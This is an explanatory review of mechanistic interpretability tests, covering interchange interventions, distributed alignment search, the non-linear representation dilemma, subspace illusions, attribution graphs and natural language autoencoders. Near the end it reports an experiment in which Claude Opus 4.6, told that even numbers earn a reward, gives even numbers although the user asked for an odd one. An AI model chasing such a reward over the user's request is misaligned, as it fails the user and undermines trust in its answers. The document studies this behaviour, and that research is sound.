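L is the network, H is the algorithm, and I is a change to the network, such as feeding it 1, 2, 3 and setting h₁ to 9. "Solve" means running the system and recording the value of every variable. The function ω turns the change to the network into the matching change to the algorithm, here feeding it 1, 2, 3 and setting S to 9. The alignment map τ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables.

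We can change the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the change, apply it to the algorithm and run the algorithm. Both procedures must give the same values for every change that ω covers. For network A, we therefore have to test swapping h₁ alone, h₂ alone and both at once.

To build an alignment map, a researcher assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of activations and ignores the rest. The values a group takes on the input 4, 5, 6 then translate to the value the algorithm computes for that variable on the same input. If two inputs produce the same activations but different values of S, no consistent translation exists, and the algorithm immediately fails as an explanation.

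The condition either holds or it doesn't. IIA is the graded version, and it compares only the outputs.

### Sentences with quantifiers

Geiger and colleagues applied the test to natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and classifies the hypothesis as following from the premise, contradicting it, or neither. Their sentences combine quantifiers, negation and modifiers. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread".

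One study compared a BERT model, which got 88.5% of the test examples right, with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads word by word, which got 46.3%. The proposed algorithm matches up the phrases of two sentences, finds how each pair of phrases is related, and combines these relations step by step into a label for the two sentences.

The premise "some happy baker sings" contradicts the hypothesis "no baker sings", because all happy bakers are bakers. Suppose we replace the relation between the noun phrases with one from another example, in which the hypothesis has the narrower phrase. The label should become neutral, because "some person sings" and "no baker sings" can both be true. If BERT stores this relation in a particular activation vector, copying that vector from the other example should also change BERT's label from contradiction to neutral.

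Geiger and colleagues tested 13 such relations one at a time, trying dozens of locations in BERT for each. They took 1,000 examples that the model labelled correctly and ran all one million swaps between them. They then found the largest set of examples within which every swap, in both directions, gave the label the algorithm predicts, and reported that instead of IIA. The set also had to include at least one swap for which the algorithm predicts a change of label.

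| Relation | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrases | 38.3% | 0.7% |
| Negation | 21.4% | 0.7% |
| Object adjectives | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Subject quantifiers | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Subject nouns | 5.5% | 1.2% |

The 38.3% is better than it looks. If a fifth of all swaps failed at random, the largest such set among 1,000 examples would contain only about 20. A set of 383 means the failures are concentrated in certain examples and BERT follows this part of the algorithm consistently on the others. However, the researchers found the set by looking at the results, so they have no rule for telling whether a new example belongs to it. Requiring only one swap with a predicted change is also lenient, since the algorithm might predict no change for many of the other swaps in the set.

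They also tried 22 variants of the best algorithm, whose intermediate variable combined one or two fewer words, or one more. All did worse, some by a lot. But the variant that added the premise's subject noun still scored 37.2%, so the experiment hardly distinguishes it from the original.

### Probes and attribution scores on the same network

Probes detected the relation between the object noun phrases at nearly every location tested in BERT, even after the researchers subtracted the accuracy that the same kind of probe reached on meaningless labels. But swaps had the predicted effect at only a few locations, the best of which was in the fourth layer, above the premise's object adjective.

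Geiger and colleagues treat attribution methods more favourably because some measure causal effects. Integrated gradients, for example, moves an activation gradually from a baseline value to its actual value and adds up the effects on the output. Its scores sum to the difference in output between the two values. *Causal Abstraction* points out that if the baseline is the activation's value on another input, this difference is exactly the effect of an interchange intervention, though integrated gradients is an inefficient way to compute it.

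They object that a score measures only how much an activation contributes. A high score for h₁ in network A would show that h₁ matters, but not that it holds x + y or that the network then adds z to it.

### Distributed alignment search

So far, each variable has had its own separate group of activations. A network may instead spread two variables over the same activations. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this with a tiny network in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The network takes two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1:

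h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

The proposed algorithm stores p in one place and q in another, then combines them. If h₁ holds p, copying its value from the run where p and q are both 1 into the run where p = 0 and q = 1 should change the answer to "true". But the new sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is still "false". A similar swap of h₂ also fails. The other 30 of 32 possible swaps succeed, so the IIA is about 94%.

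The weights have rotated the pair (p, q) by 20 degrees. Rotating (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees gives the coordinates y₁ = p and y₂ = q. If the tester swaps y₁ and then reapplies the 20-degree rotation, the sum becomes 1.88 and the answer is "true". All 32 swaps now succeed. The proposed algorithm was correct, and the earlier failures came from swapping the wrong activations.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a rotation automatically. For a layer's activation vector h, it computes

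h′ = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_base + P₁Rh_source)

R rotates the vector, P₁ keeps the coordinates that are supposed to hold the variable, P₀ keeps the rest, and R⁻¹ rotates the result back. The search starts with some rotation, makes swaps, compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's predictions, and adjusts R to reduce the errors. The network's weights stay fixed.

The first real test used a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. A small network learned the task perfectly. The natural algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results.

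| Variables in the algorithm | Best IIA with DAS | Best IIA with groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Which object comes first | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Guessing would score about 0.50. The scores are somewhat inflated because each is the best of three runs for its setting and was measured on the same swaps used to fit the rotation. The search had the same advantage with the third algorithm but still scored little better than guessing.

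### A perfect score for a variable that wasn't there

In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues used a BERT model trained on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" in the premise and "car" in the hypothesis. The proposed algorithm works out whether the first word entails the second and reverses the result if the sentence contains a negation. Using DAS, they found an "entailment" variable in the ninth layer with an IIA of 100%.

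The researchers then searched inside this variable with a second rotation. The variable split almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. BERT was apparently storing "taxi" and "car" separately. Copying both words into another run also copies the relation between them, so every swap worked as predicted even if BERT had not yet computed the relation.

The same check on the hierarchical equality network gave an IIA of about 51%, so the researchers could not split its "first pair matches" variable into separate objects. Without this check, the two networks would have seemed equally good evidence of an abstract relation.

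### A price comparison in Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* applied an extended version of DAS to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The extended version learns during the search how many rotated coordinates each variable gets, a number the researcher has to choose in the original method. Alpaca's prompt contains a price range and an amount, and its task is to answer "yes" only if the amount is in the range. Alpaca is right 85% of the time.

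The study compared four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly. Suppose the base input is $3.50 with a range of $1.30 to $8.55, and the source input is $2.00 with a range of $4.00 to $9.00. One algorithm checks whether the amount is above the lower limit, and copying that result from the source changes the answer to "no". Another measures the amount's distance from the middle of the range. Copying the source's midpoint, $6.50, puts $3.50 at a distance of $3.00. This is less than $3.625, half the width of the original range, so the answer remains "yes".

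| Variables in the algorithm | Highest IIA | With a random rotation (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Above the lower limit; below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two algorithms that check limits clearly did best. They are compatible, because the first differs from the second only in having no separate variable for the upper-limit check. The other two algorithms scored only 10 to 12 points above a random rotation.

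A rotation has millions of adjustable numbers, so it might have fitted the training examples without finding anything general. The researchers therefore kept the learned rotation and changed the task. A rotation learned on the range $5.49 to $8.49 had an IIA of 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on $2.51 to $5.51. The IIA was 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text before the prompt and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". On a version of the network with random weights, the search reached an IIA of up to 0.69, but this fell to 0 in the same checks.

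These transfers are better evidence than the original scores. A result of "above the lower limit" should be usable with any range and any wording of the answer, and Alpaca's activations behaved that way.

### One theory for several methods

*Causal Abstraction* argues that activation patching, causal scrubbing, concept erasure and steering are special cases of the same theory. In each case, the researcher changes a network and predicts the result from a simpler causal model, so the methods should differ only in the changes made and the causal model used.

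Suppose a restaurant classifier has an activation h, which is +1 for reviews that praise the service and −1 for the rest, and it labels a review positive if h is above zero. A researcher erases h by setting it to 0, expecting the label of every review that praises the service to change to negative. The corresponding simple model has three variables: the review X, a switch Z, and the label Y.

- If Z = 0, Y is the classifier's usual label.
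- If Z = 1 and the review praises the service, Y is negative.
- If Z = 1 and the review doesn't praise the service, Y is the usual label.

The function ω matches "set h to 0" with "set Z to 1". The alignment map τ gives Z the value 0 if h has its normal value for the review being processed, and 1 otherwise. The equation from the definition then holds exactly when the erasure has the predicted effect on every review, which it does here.

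This translation also shows that an erasure test leaves out the opinion of the service, because the simple model has a switch but no variable for that opinion. A second classifier could store the opinion in another activation, g, and label a review positive if g × h is above zero, with h equal to 1 on every review. Setting h to 0 would make all its labels negative too, so it would pass the same test, although h carries no information about service. An interchange intervention would distinguish the two classifiers, because copying h from a review without praise would flip the label in the first but not in the second.

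| Method | Change to the network | Matching variable in the simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention | Copy an activation from another input | The quantity it is supposed to hold |
| Concept erasure | Remove the information about a concept | An on/off switch |
| Causal scrubbing | Resample activations that should be equivalent | An on/off switch |
| Steering | Add a vector to the activations | Whatever effect the researcher predicts |

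Causal scrubbing starts from a detailed hypothesis but has only a switch, because the tester uses the hypothesis only to choose replacement inputs and never changes a variable in it to get a new prediction. Steering can push activations to values that no input produces, so *Causal Abstraction* treats it as evidence about how to control a network but not about how the network normally reasons.

The translations are correct, but they are easy to produce because researchers can choose the simple model and the set of changes. Translating a method into the theory therefore doesn't show that the method is a good test. The theory is more useful for comparing methods, since researchers who use it must state which changes a test covered and what each one was supposed to do.

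### What an IIA of 80% supports

An IIA of 80% would be strong evidence for an algorithm on the three-digit sum, where a network that ignores the intermediate sum scores 6.7%. It would be weaker evidence on a yes-or-no task where a random rotation already scores 60%, because 80% is only halfway between 60% and a perfect score.

The network's accuracy also affects the IIA. If the algorithm always gives the right answer but the network is right only 85% of the time, the network's mistakes will usually keep the IIA from getting much above 85%. The IIA can exceed the network's accuracy, as Alpaca's 0.90 shows, because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake. An algorithm could reach 100% on an inaccurate network only if it predicted the network's errors.

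A network with an IIA of about 80% may follow the algorithm on 80% of inputs, or its failures may be scattered over all inputs. For example, an adding network might use x + y when z is 7 or less, but compute the whole sum at once when z is 8 or 9. Swapping its intermediate sum gives an IIA of about 81%, and the algorithm is exactly right for four-fifths of the inputs. If the failures were scattered instead, nobody could say in advance when to trust the algorithm. A researcher should therefore also report which swaps failed.

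A third possibility is that the algorithm is right and the alignment is wrong. The network with inputs p and q scored 94% before the researchers rotated its activations and 100% afterward. A low score is therefore evidence against the combination of an algorithm and the chosen activations, not against the algorithm alone. *Interpretability at Scale* doesn't regard failure to find an alignment, even after a long search, as proof that the structure is absent, because a rotation can miss variables that the network stores in a non-linear form.

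Given the 80% score, about four in five similar swaps should work. The score is also a reason to prefer this algorithm to a rival that scored much lower, provided that both had the same freedom in the search and similar baselines. It doesn't justify relying on the algorithm for other kinds of input unless the alignment also transfers to them, as it did in Alpaca.

A score of 100% on every possible swap would show that the algorithm correctly describes the network, though perhaps not uniquely. This assumes that the alignment map is restricted, for example to a rotation. Without any restriction, and under mild assumptions, some map provably gives a perfect match between the network and any algorithm that produces the right answers.

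## When the test succeeds on an untrained network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that an unrestricted alignment map can match a network to any algorithm that gives the right answers. Sutter and colleagues also fitted complicated maps to networks with random weights, which can't do the task, and got IIA scores of up to 100%.

### Why some map always works

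The theorem has five assumptions:

- Someone could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations would make the rest of the network give each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
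- The network solves the task.

The three-digit sum shows how the proof works. The algorithm again starts with S = x + y, and we assume that each of the 1,000 inputs produces different activations in the network. Our map translates the activations into two code numbers, so the input 1, 3, 5 becomes (135, 135) and the input 4, 5, 6 becomes (456, 456). We declare that the first number holds S, which is true in a sense, because anyone who sees 456 can look up that x + y is 9.

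Now we copy the first number from the run on 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 3, 5. The result is the pair (456, 135). The map has to turn this pair back into activations, and we can choose which ones because no input produces this pair. The algorithm predicts 9 + 5 = 14, so we choose activations that make the network output 14. If we do this for every mixed pair, the IIA is 100%.

A rival algorithm that starts with y + z predicts 11 + 1 = 12 for the same swap. We can make this algorithm pass the test too by choosing different activations so that the same network outputs 12.

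An untrained network doesn't meet the last assumption. It can still get a high score because IIA counts only runs with a swap, and the map can control the output of those runs.

### Perfect scores with random weights

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried three kinds of map: groups of neurons, rotations, and small neural networks. The networks are non-linear and have to be reversible so that swapped values can be turned back into activations.

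They began with hierarchical equality, where a network decides whether two pairs of objects either both match or both don't. With rotations, the scores of the two algorithms that check pairs for equality fell substantially in the third layer, as if the network no longer stored the results there in a simple form. With non-linear maps, the scores were nearly perfect in all three layers. On untrained networks, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%, where guessing would give about 50%. Simpler maps caught up as training went on.

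A third algorithm, which copies the first object, stayed near 50% with every map, despite the theorem. The non-linear map did fit this algorithm when trained on only 1,000 examples, so Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small to hold all the choices that the proof requires.

In another experiment, the researchers knew the right explanation in advance. The task was to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)", where each letter stands for whether two objects match. "b and (a or c)" always gives the same answer but has different intermediate steps. The researchers trained one network to follow each algorithm, then tested both algorithms on both networks. The table gives the approximate IIA in the layer where they had trained the network to store the steps.

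| Algorithm the network follows | Map | IIA of "(a and b) or (b and c)" | IIA of "b and (a or c)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a and b) or (b and c) | Linear | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| (a and b) or (b and c) | Non-linear | Near 1.00 | Near 1.00 |
| b and (a or c) | Linear | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| b and (a or c) | Non-linear | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The linear map identified the right algorithm both times, while the non-linear map could hardly distinguish them.

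For indirect object identification, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the sentence repeats the first name or the second. With a non-linear map, the IIA was 100% on untrained models of all four sizes. The two smallest models, which never learned the task, scored lower after training than before.

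The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers scored nearly 100% before the first training step and throughout training. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later, and a rotation came close to 100% only on the fully trained model. The rotation's score roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

### What still counts as evidence

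These results show that a high IIA is not evidence that a network implements an algorithm when the map is unrestricted. They don't affect tests that fix the map in advance. For example, swapping the activation that holds x + y still shows when a network computes this sum but never uses it.

The theorem doesn't apply to tests that allow only linear maps, and the experiment with two known algorithms is good evidence for using this restriction. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that recurrent networks store sequences in a non-linear form, which a linear map can miss. A test with a linear map can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing, as it did with a rotation on the version of Alpaca with random weights.

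One could also allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. However, nobody knows how large the penalty should be when, for example, a rotation scores 85% and an eight-layer map scores 99%. Researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who restricts the map may miss what the network computes, one who doesn't will find whatever they propose, and there is no principled way to choose a limit in between.

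Testing on new inputs is more promising. In the main experiment on indirect objects, the test sentences were new but used the same names as the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a working map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100% and the rotation scored reasonably high. This gap between the trained and untrained models is much better evidence than the original 100%.

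But testing on new inputs doesn't always expose the problem. The objects in the hierarchical equality task are random lists of numbers, so almost every test input was new, and untrained networks still scored over 80%. A memorised table could not have done this, so the map itself had probably learned to compare the objects.

Running the same search on an untrained network shows how much of a score the map can produce without training. With the original names, an untrained model scored 100%, so this control would have exposed the problem immediately. But a higher score after training doesn't confirm an algorithm, since the trained network's activations may just be easier to work with. A lower score doesn't refute one either, because training can make the necessary information harder for the map to reach. Sutter and colleagues suggest this is why the smallest Pythia models got worse.

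Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the map case by case, and using a linear one if there is reason to think the network stores the variables linearly. Whichever map is used, the test should use new kinds of input and include an untrained network for comparison.

### Several algorithms that pass the same test

Even with a very simple map, more than one algorithm may fit the network. Suppose a network stores three digits separately, as h₁ = x, h₂ = y and h₃ = z, and adds them in one step. If we copy h₁ and h₂ from the run on 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 3, 5, the output is 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, as the algorithm that starts with x + y predicts. If we copy h₂ and h₃ instead, the output is 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, as the algorithm that starts with y + z predicts. Both algorithms have an IIA of 100% on all possible swaps, although the network never computes x + y or y + z.

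A more detailed test helps in this case. Swapping h₁ alone also has a predictable effect, which shows that the supposed sum is two separate digits. A similar check showed that BERT's "entailment" variable was two stored words.

Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, as showing that several algorithms can match the same network and that a single algorithm can match different parts of it. A researcher who stops after finding one match therefore can't claim that it is the only one.

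### The subspace illusion

A test can also mislead when the map is linear and the researcher swaps only one direction. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda show how such a swap can send a signal along a path the network doesn't normally use.

Makelov and colleagues' toy network can serve as a review classifier. Let x be +1 if a review praises the service and −1 if it criticises the service. One component of the classifier holds two numbers, a = x and b = 0. The output is 2b + x, where x reaches the output by another route, and the label is positive if the output is above zero. The output doesn't depend on a. Changing b would change the output, but b is 0 for every review, so they call b dormant.

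We now take a critical review, for which (a, b) is (−1, 0), and copy in values from a favourable one, for which it is (1, 0). We can copy a, b or both, or only the part of the activation along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71). This part is −0.71 for the critical review and 0.71 for the favourable one, a difference of 1.41. To copy it, we add 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or (1, 1), to the critical review's activation, which gives (0, 1).

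| What we swap | (a, b) afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| a | (1, 0) | −1 |
| b | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Both | (1, 0) | −1 |
| The diagonal | (0, 1) | +1 |

Swapping the diagonal flips the label, as if the component carried the reviewer's opinion of the service to the classifier. But replacing the whole component has no effect. The diagonal differs between the two reviews only because of a, and it affects the output only because of b.

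Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the indirect object task. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that carries the position of the names. They searched the neurons of the eighth MLP layer, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to this task, and separately the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference after each swap. A fall of more than 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

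| What they swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when the part that doesn't affect the layer's output is removed, and swapping the whole layer slightly helps the model. The residual stream direction does well in all three tests. Every part of the residual stream affects some later component, so Makelov and colleagues instead removed the part that doesn't affect the name mover heads. They consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion because signals at that position in the text can't bypass it.

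Many such directions can exist in the layer because at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers.

They also tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Swapping one learned direction could change the answer to "The Eiffel Tower is in" from Paris to Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the model ignores or swapped the whole layer. This may explain an earlier finding that researchers can edit a fact by changing a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

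### Are these illusions?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a correct direction will usually have a part that those layers ignore.

They demonstrate this with the toy network. If we write the direct route as a third number, c = x, the output is 2b + c. Makelov and colleagues regard c as the direction that the network really uses. But raising b by 1 and lowering c by 2 leaves the output unchanged, so c also has an ignored part. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that a swap along c from x = 5 into x = 1 raises the output from 1 to 5, while a swap along the remaining part raises it only to 1.8. The correct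 direction therefore seems to fail the removal test.

This calculation is flawed because the formula for a swap assumes a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Once we rescale the direction, the output is 5 and the full effect returns. Rescaling therefore removes the apparent illusion, rather than making it larger as claimed in a footnote in the reply.

The correction doesn't fix the removal test in the toy network, however, because the diagonal now passes too. The output is a single number, so removing the ignored part from either direction leaves the same direction. Only swapping a and b together reveals the problem with the diagonal. This test depends on treating a and b as one component and c as another. That distinction is artificial in such a small network, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, but in GPT-2 the boundary between an MLP layer and the rest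 of the model is real.

Wu and colleagues also object that the swaps in the MLP layer had an IIA of at most 4.2%, which they would interpret as finding nothing. The objection is reasonable for the first experiment, because a researcher relying on IIA would not have been misled. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share the task, so one of them can matter without changing the answer by itself. The objection doesn't apply to the factual recall experiment, where the swaps did change the answers.

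Researchers disagree mainly about what to conclude from a successful swap. The toy component can also be described as having two diagonals that both carry the reviewer's opinion but whose opposite effects normally cancel out. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case of this as a discovery about the network's latent structure. Makelov and colleagues think real cancellation is unlikely, because their results suggest that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would need to contain such a pair.

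If an explanation is meant to identify what the output depends on in ordinary use, Makelov and colleagues are right that the diagonal is misleading. Wu and colleagues are right that having an ignored part doesn't discredit a direction. A researcher should therefore also swap the whole component. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that even the direction Makelov and colleagues consider faithful had a larger effect than swapping the whole component, 140.7% against 123.6%. A larger effect is a reason to investigate a direction further, but not enough to reject it.

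### Activations that no input produces

After the diagonal swap, the component holds (0, 1), although every real review gives (1, 0) or (−1, 0). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often push activations off-distribution in this way. The paper distinguishes harmless changes, which have no effect on later parts of the network, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways. In the example, setting a to 0 is harmless and setting b to 1 is pernicious.

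Their remedy is a modified version of a training penalty called the counterfactual latent loss. It keeps the altered activations closer to those the model produces naturally. They report that this makes harmful changes less likely while keeping the interventions informative.

However, distance from natural activations is only a rough guide to harm. The states (0, 0) and (−1, 1) are equally far from the nearest real review, but only the second changes the label of a critical review. The size of the change is no better a guide. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that swapping one learned direction never moves an activation further than swapping the whole activation. The diagonal swap moved the activation by 1.41 and flipped the label, while the full swap moved it by 2 and left the label unchanged.

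*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that Grant and colleagues leave open how to classify the harmful cases. A method for classifying them is hard to test because nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

Keeping activations realistic would not solve the problem of unrestricted maps either. The map in Sutter and colleagues' proof turns every mixed pair of codes into activations that no input produces, so a penalty for unnatural activations might rule out that map. But another map could turn (456, 135) into activations almost identical to those for 5, 5, 4, which also add up to 14. The network would then give the predicted answer from natural-looking activations, so a researcher has to restrict the map as well.

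## Do readings of activations predict what a model will do?

Most of the tests so far began with an explanation someone had proposed for one narrow task. People who use a large language model more often want to know why it gave a particular answer, and may have no explanation to start from. Some tools suggest one by reading the model's activations. A few of these suggestions have passed interventional tests, but such tests take a lot of work for each prompt, so researchers have also built tools that describe activations in words.

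### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues investigated this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) with an attribution graph, a diagram of how features inside a model influence one another and the output on a single prompt.

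The graph describes a substitute model rather than Haiku itself. Haiku's neurons respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate Haiku's MLP layers using 30 million features that are easier to label. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* explains that this network replaces those layers in the substitute model. The substitute also copies Haiku's attention patterns and adds a correction, which nobody can interpret, wherever the transcoder is wrong on the prompt. The researchers then removed the least important features and grouped the rest by hand.

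In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to favour "Austin". A shortcut also contributes to the answer.

A substitute can reach the right answer through different steps from the model it stands in for. Haiku might go from Dallas to Texas to Austin, while the transcoder might have learned to go straight from Dallas to Austin. The graph would then leave out the Texas step. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the features' values in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that favour naming a capital, Haiku's answer was no longer a capital.

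They also suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the middle step, because the rest of the model used the new features as a representation of a state and produced that state's capital. If the features had only made words associated with California more likely, "Los Angeles" would have been a plausible answer too.

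The check on Haiku has limits. The researchers chose how strongly to suppress or activate the features, and they set some to a negative multiple of their normal value, which may have produced activations unlike those the model normally has. The effects on other features are also weaker evidence than the effects on the answer, because the method holds activations in the earlier layers fixed, so some of those effects agree with the graph automatically. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues consider the model's output the most important evidence. They also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

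### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder needs no graph and no hand-made groups. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two modified copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h and writes a few short passages of text, z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and produces a vector ĥ. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two vectors:

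loss = E[‖h − ĥ‖²]

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, earning a higher reward when the reconstructor recovers h more closely from its text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If the average guess has an error of 0.50 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the text has preserved 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 70%, of the variance. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 60–80%.

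This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In some early experiments, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this by first training both copies on summaries that another Claude model wrote of the text leading up to each activation. They also penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of those summaries.

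The texts often contain false details. For a passage about Korean history, one text mentioned a historical source that the passage never named. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The share of false statements stayed roughly constant during training, even though the reconstructions improved.

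### Identifying a state without describing its role

Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction doesn't support that description. The text has to identify the activation for the reconstructor, but it doesn't have to describe what the activation does in the model.

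Their example is a text with two parts. According to the first, the activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and according to the second, the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part already identifies the activation, deleting the second leaves the score unchanged. Replacing the second part with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only if the new words moved the reconstructed vector. In the Dallas case, by contrast, a wrong account of the "Texas" features would have predicted the wrong answer after the swap.

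Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true statements damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and that deleting false but relevant statements damaged it more than deleting irrelevant ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that they would expect this if the score rewards closeness to the right topic, since true statements are usually the closest. The test also covered only statements about the input text, not statements about what the model was doing, which are the ones people want to rely on.

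### Steering with an edited text

The developers' best reply is a set of experiments in which they change the model's behaviour by editing the verbalizer's text. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's text already mentioned a rabbit at the line break before the second line.

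Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this text. They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the resulting vectors, and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

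When the researchers replaced the activation outright with one reconstructed from the edited text, Opus 4.6's behavior did not change. This test is closer to an interchange intervention, so its failure weakens the case that the text captured the plan. The same replacement worked in Claude Haiku 3.5, in a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

The edit to the rhyme may just have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem because its edit favoured no particular number. The instructions to Opus 4.6 indicated that even numbers earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number, though without the instructions it always gave an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. This produced more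 odd answers than steering with a random vector did. However, the original behaviour is fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

They conclude that the text captures what the model believes about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice but not that it must be a belief. The added vector carries the meaning of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers earn a penalty. Steering would have the same effect if the activation instead represented the instructions or disposed the model towards certain answers.

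These experiments test the edited texts by intervention, but they don't test the reconstruction score. Šekrst and Geld suggest making them routine. If changing a statement about the activation's role doesn't change the reconstruction, the statement should count as unverified. If the reconstruction does change, a researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare the result with what the statement predicts.

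### Predicting the effect of an edit

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses a large collection of experiments on prompts to measure how often a reading of activations helps, which successful examples alone can't show. A good explanation should help someone predict how the model will behave after a change to the prompt. All four authors worked on activation oracles, one of the three tools tested, and three also worked on natural language autoencoders, so the result doesn't come from rivals of these methods.

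Their program, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 looks through the responses for unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and samples the model again after each one. Another model answers a fixed yes-or-no question about every response, which gives the rate of the behaviour before and after the edit. Each investigation for the evaluation data costs about $1.90 in Opus fees, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

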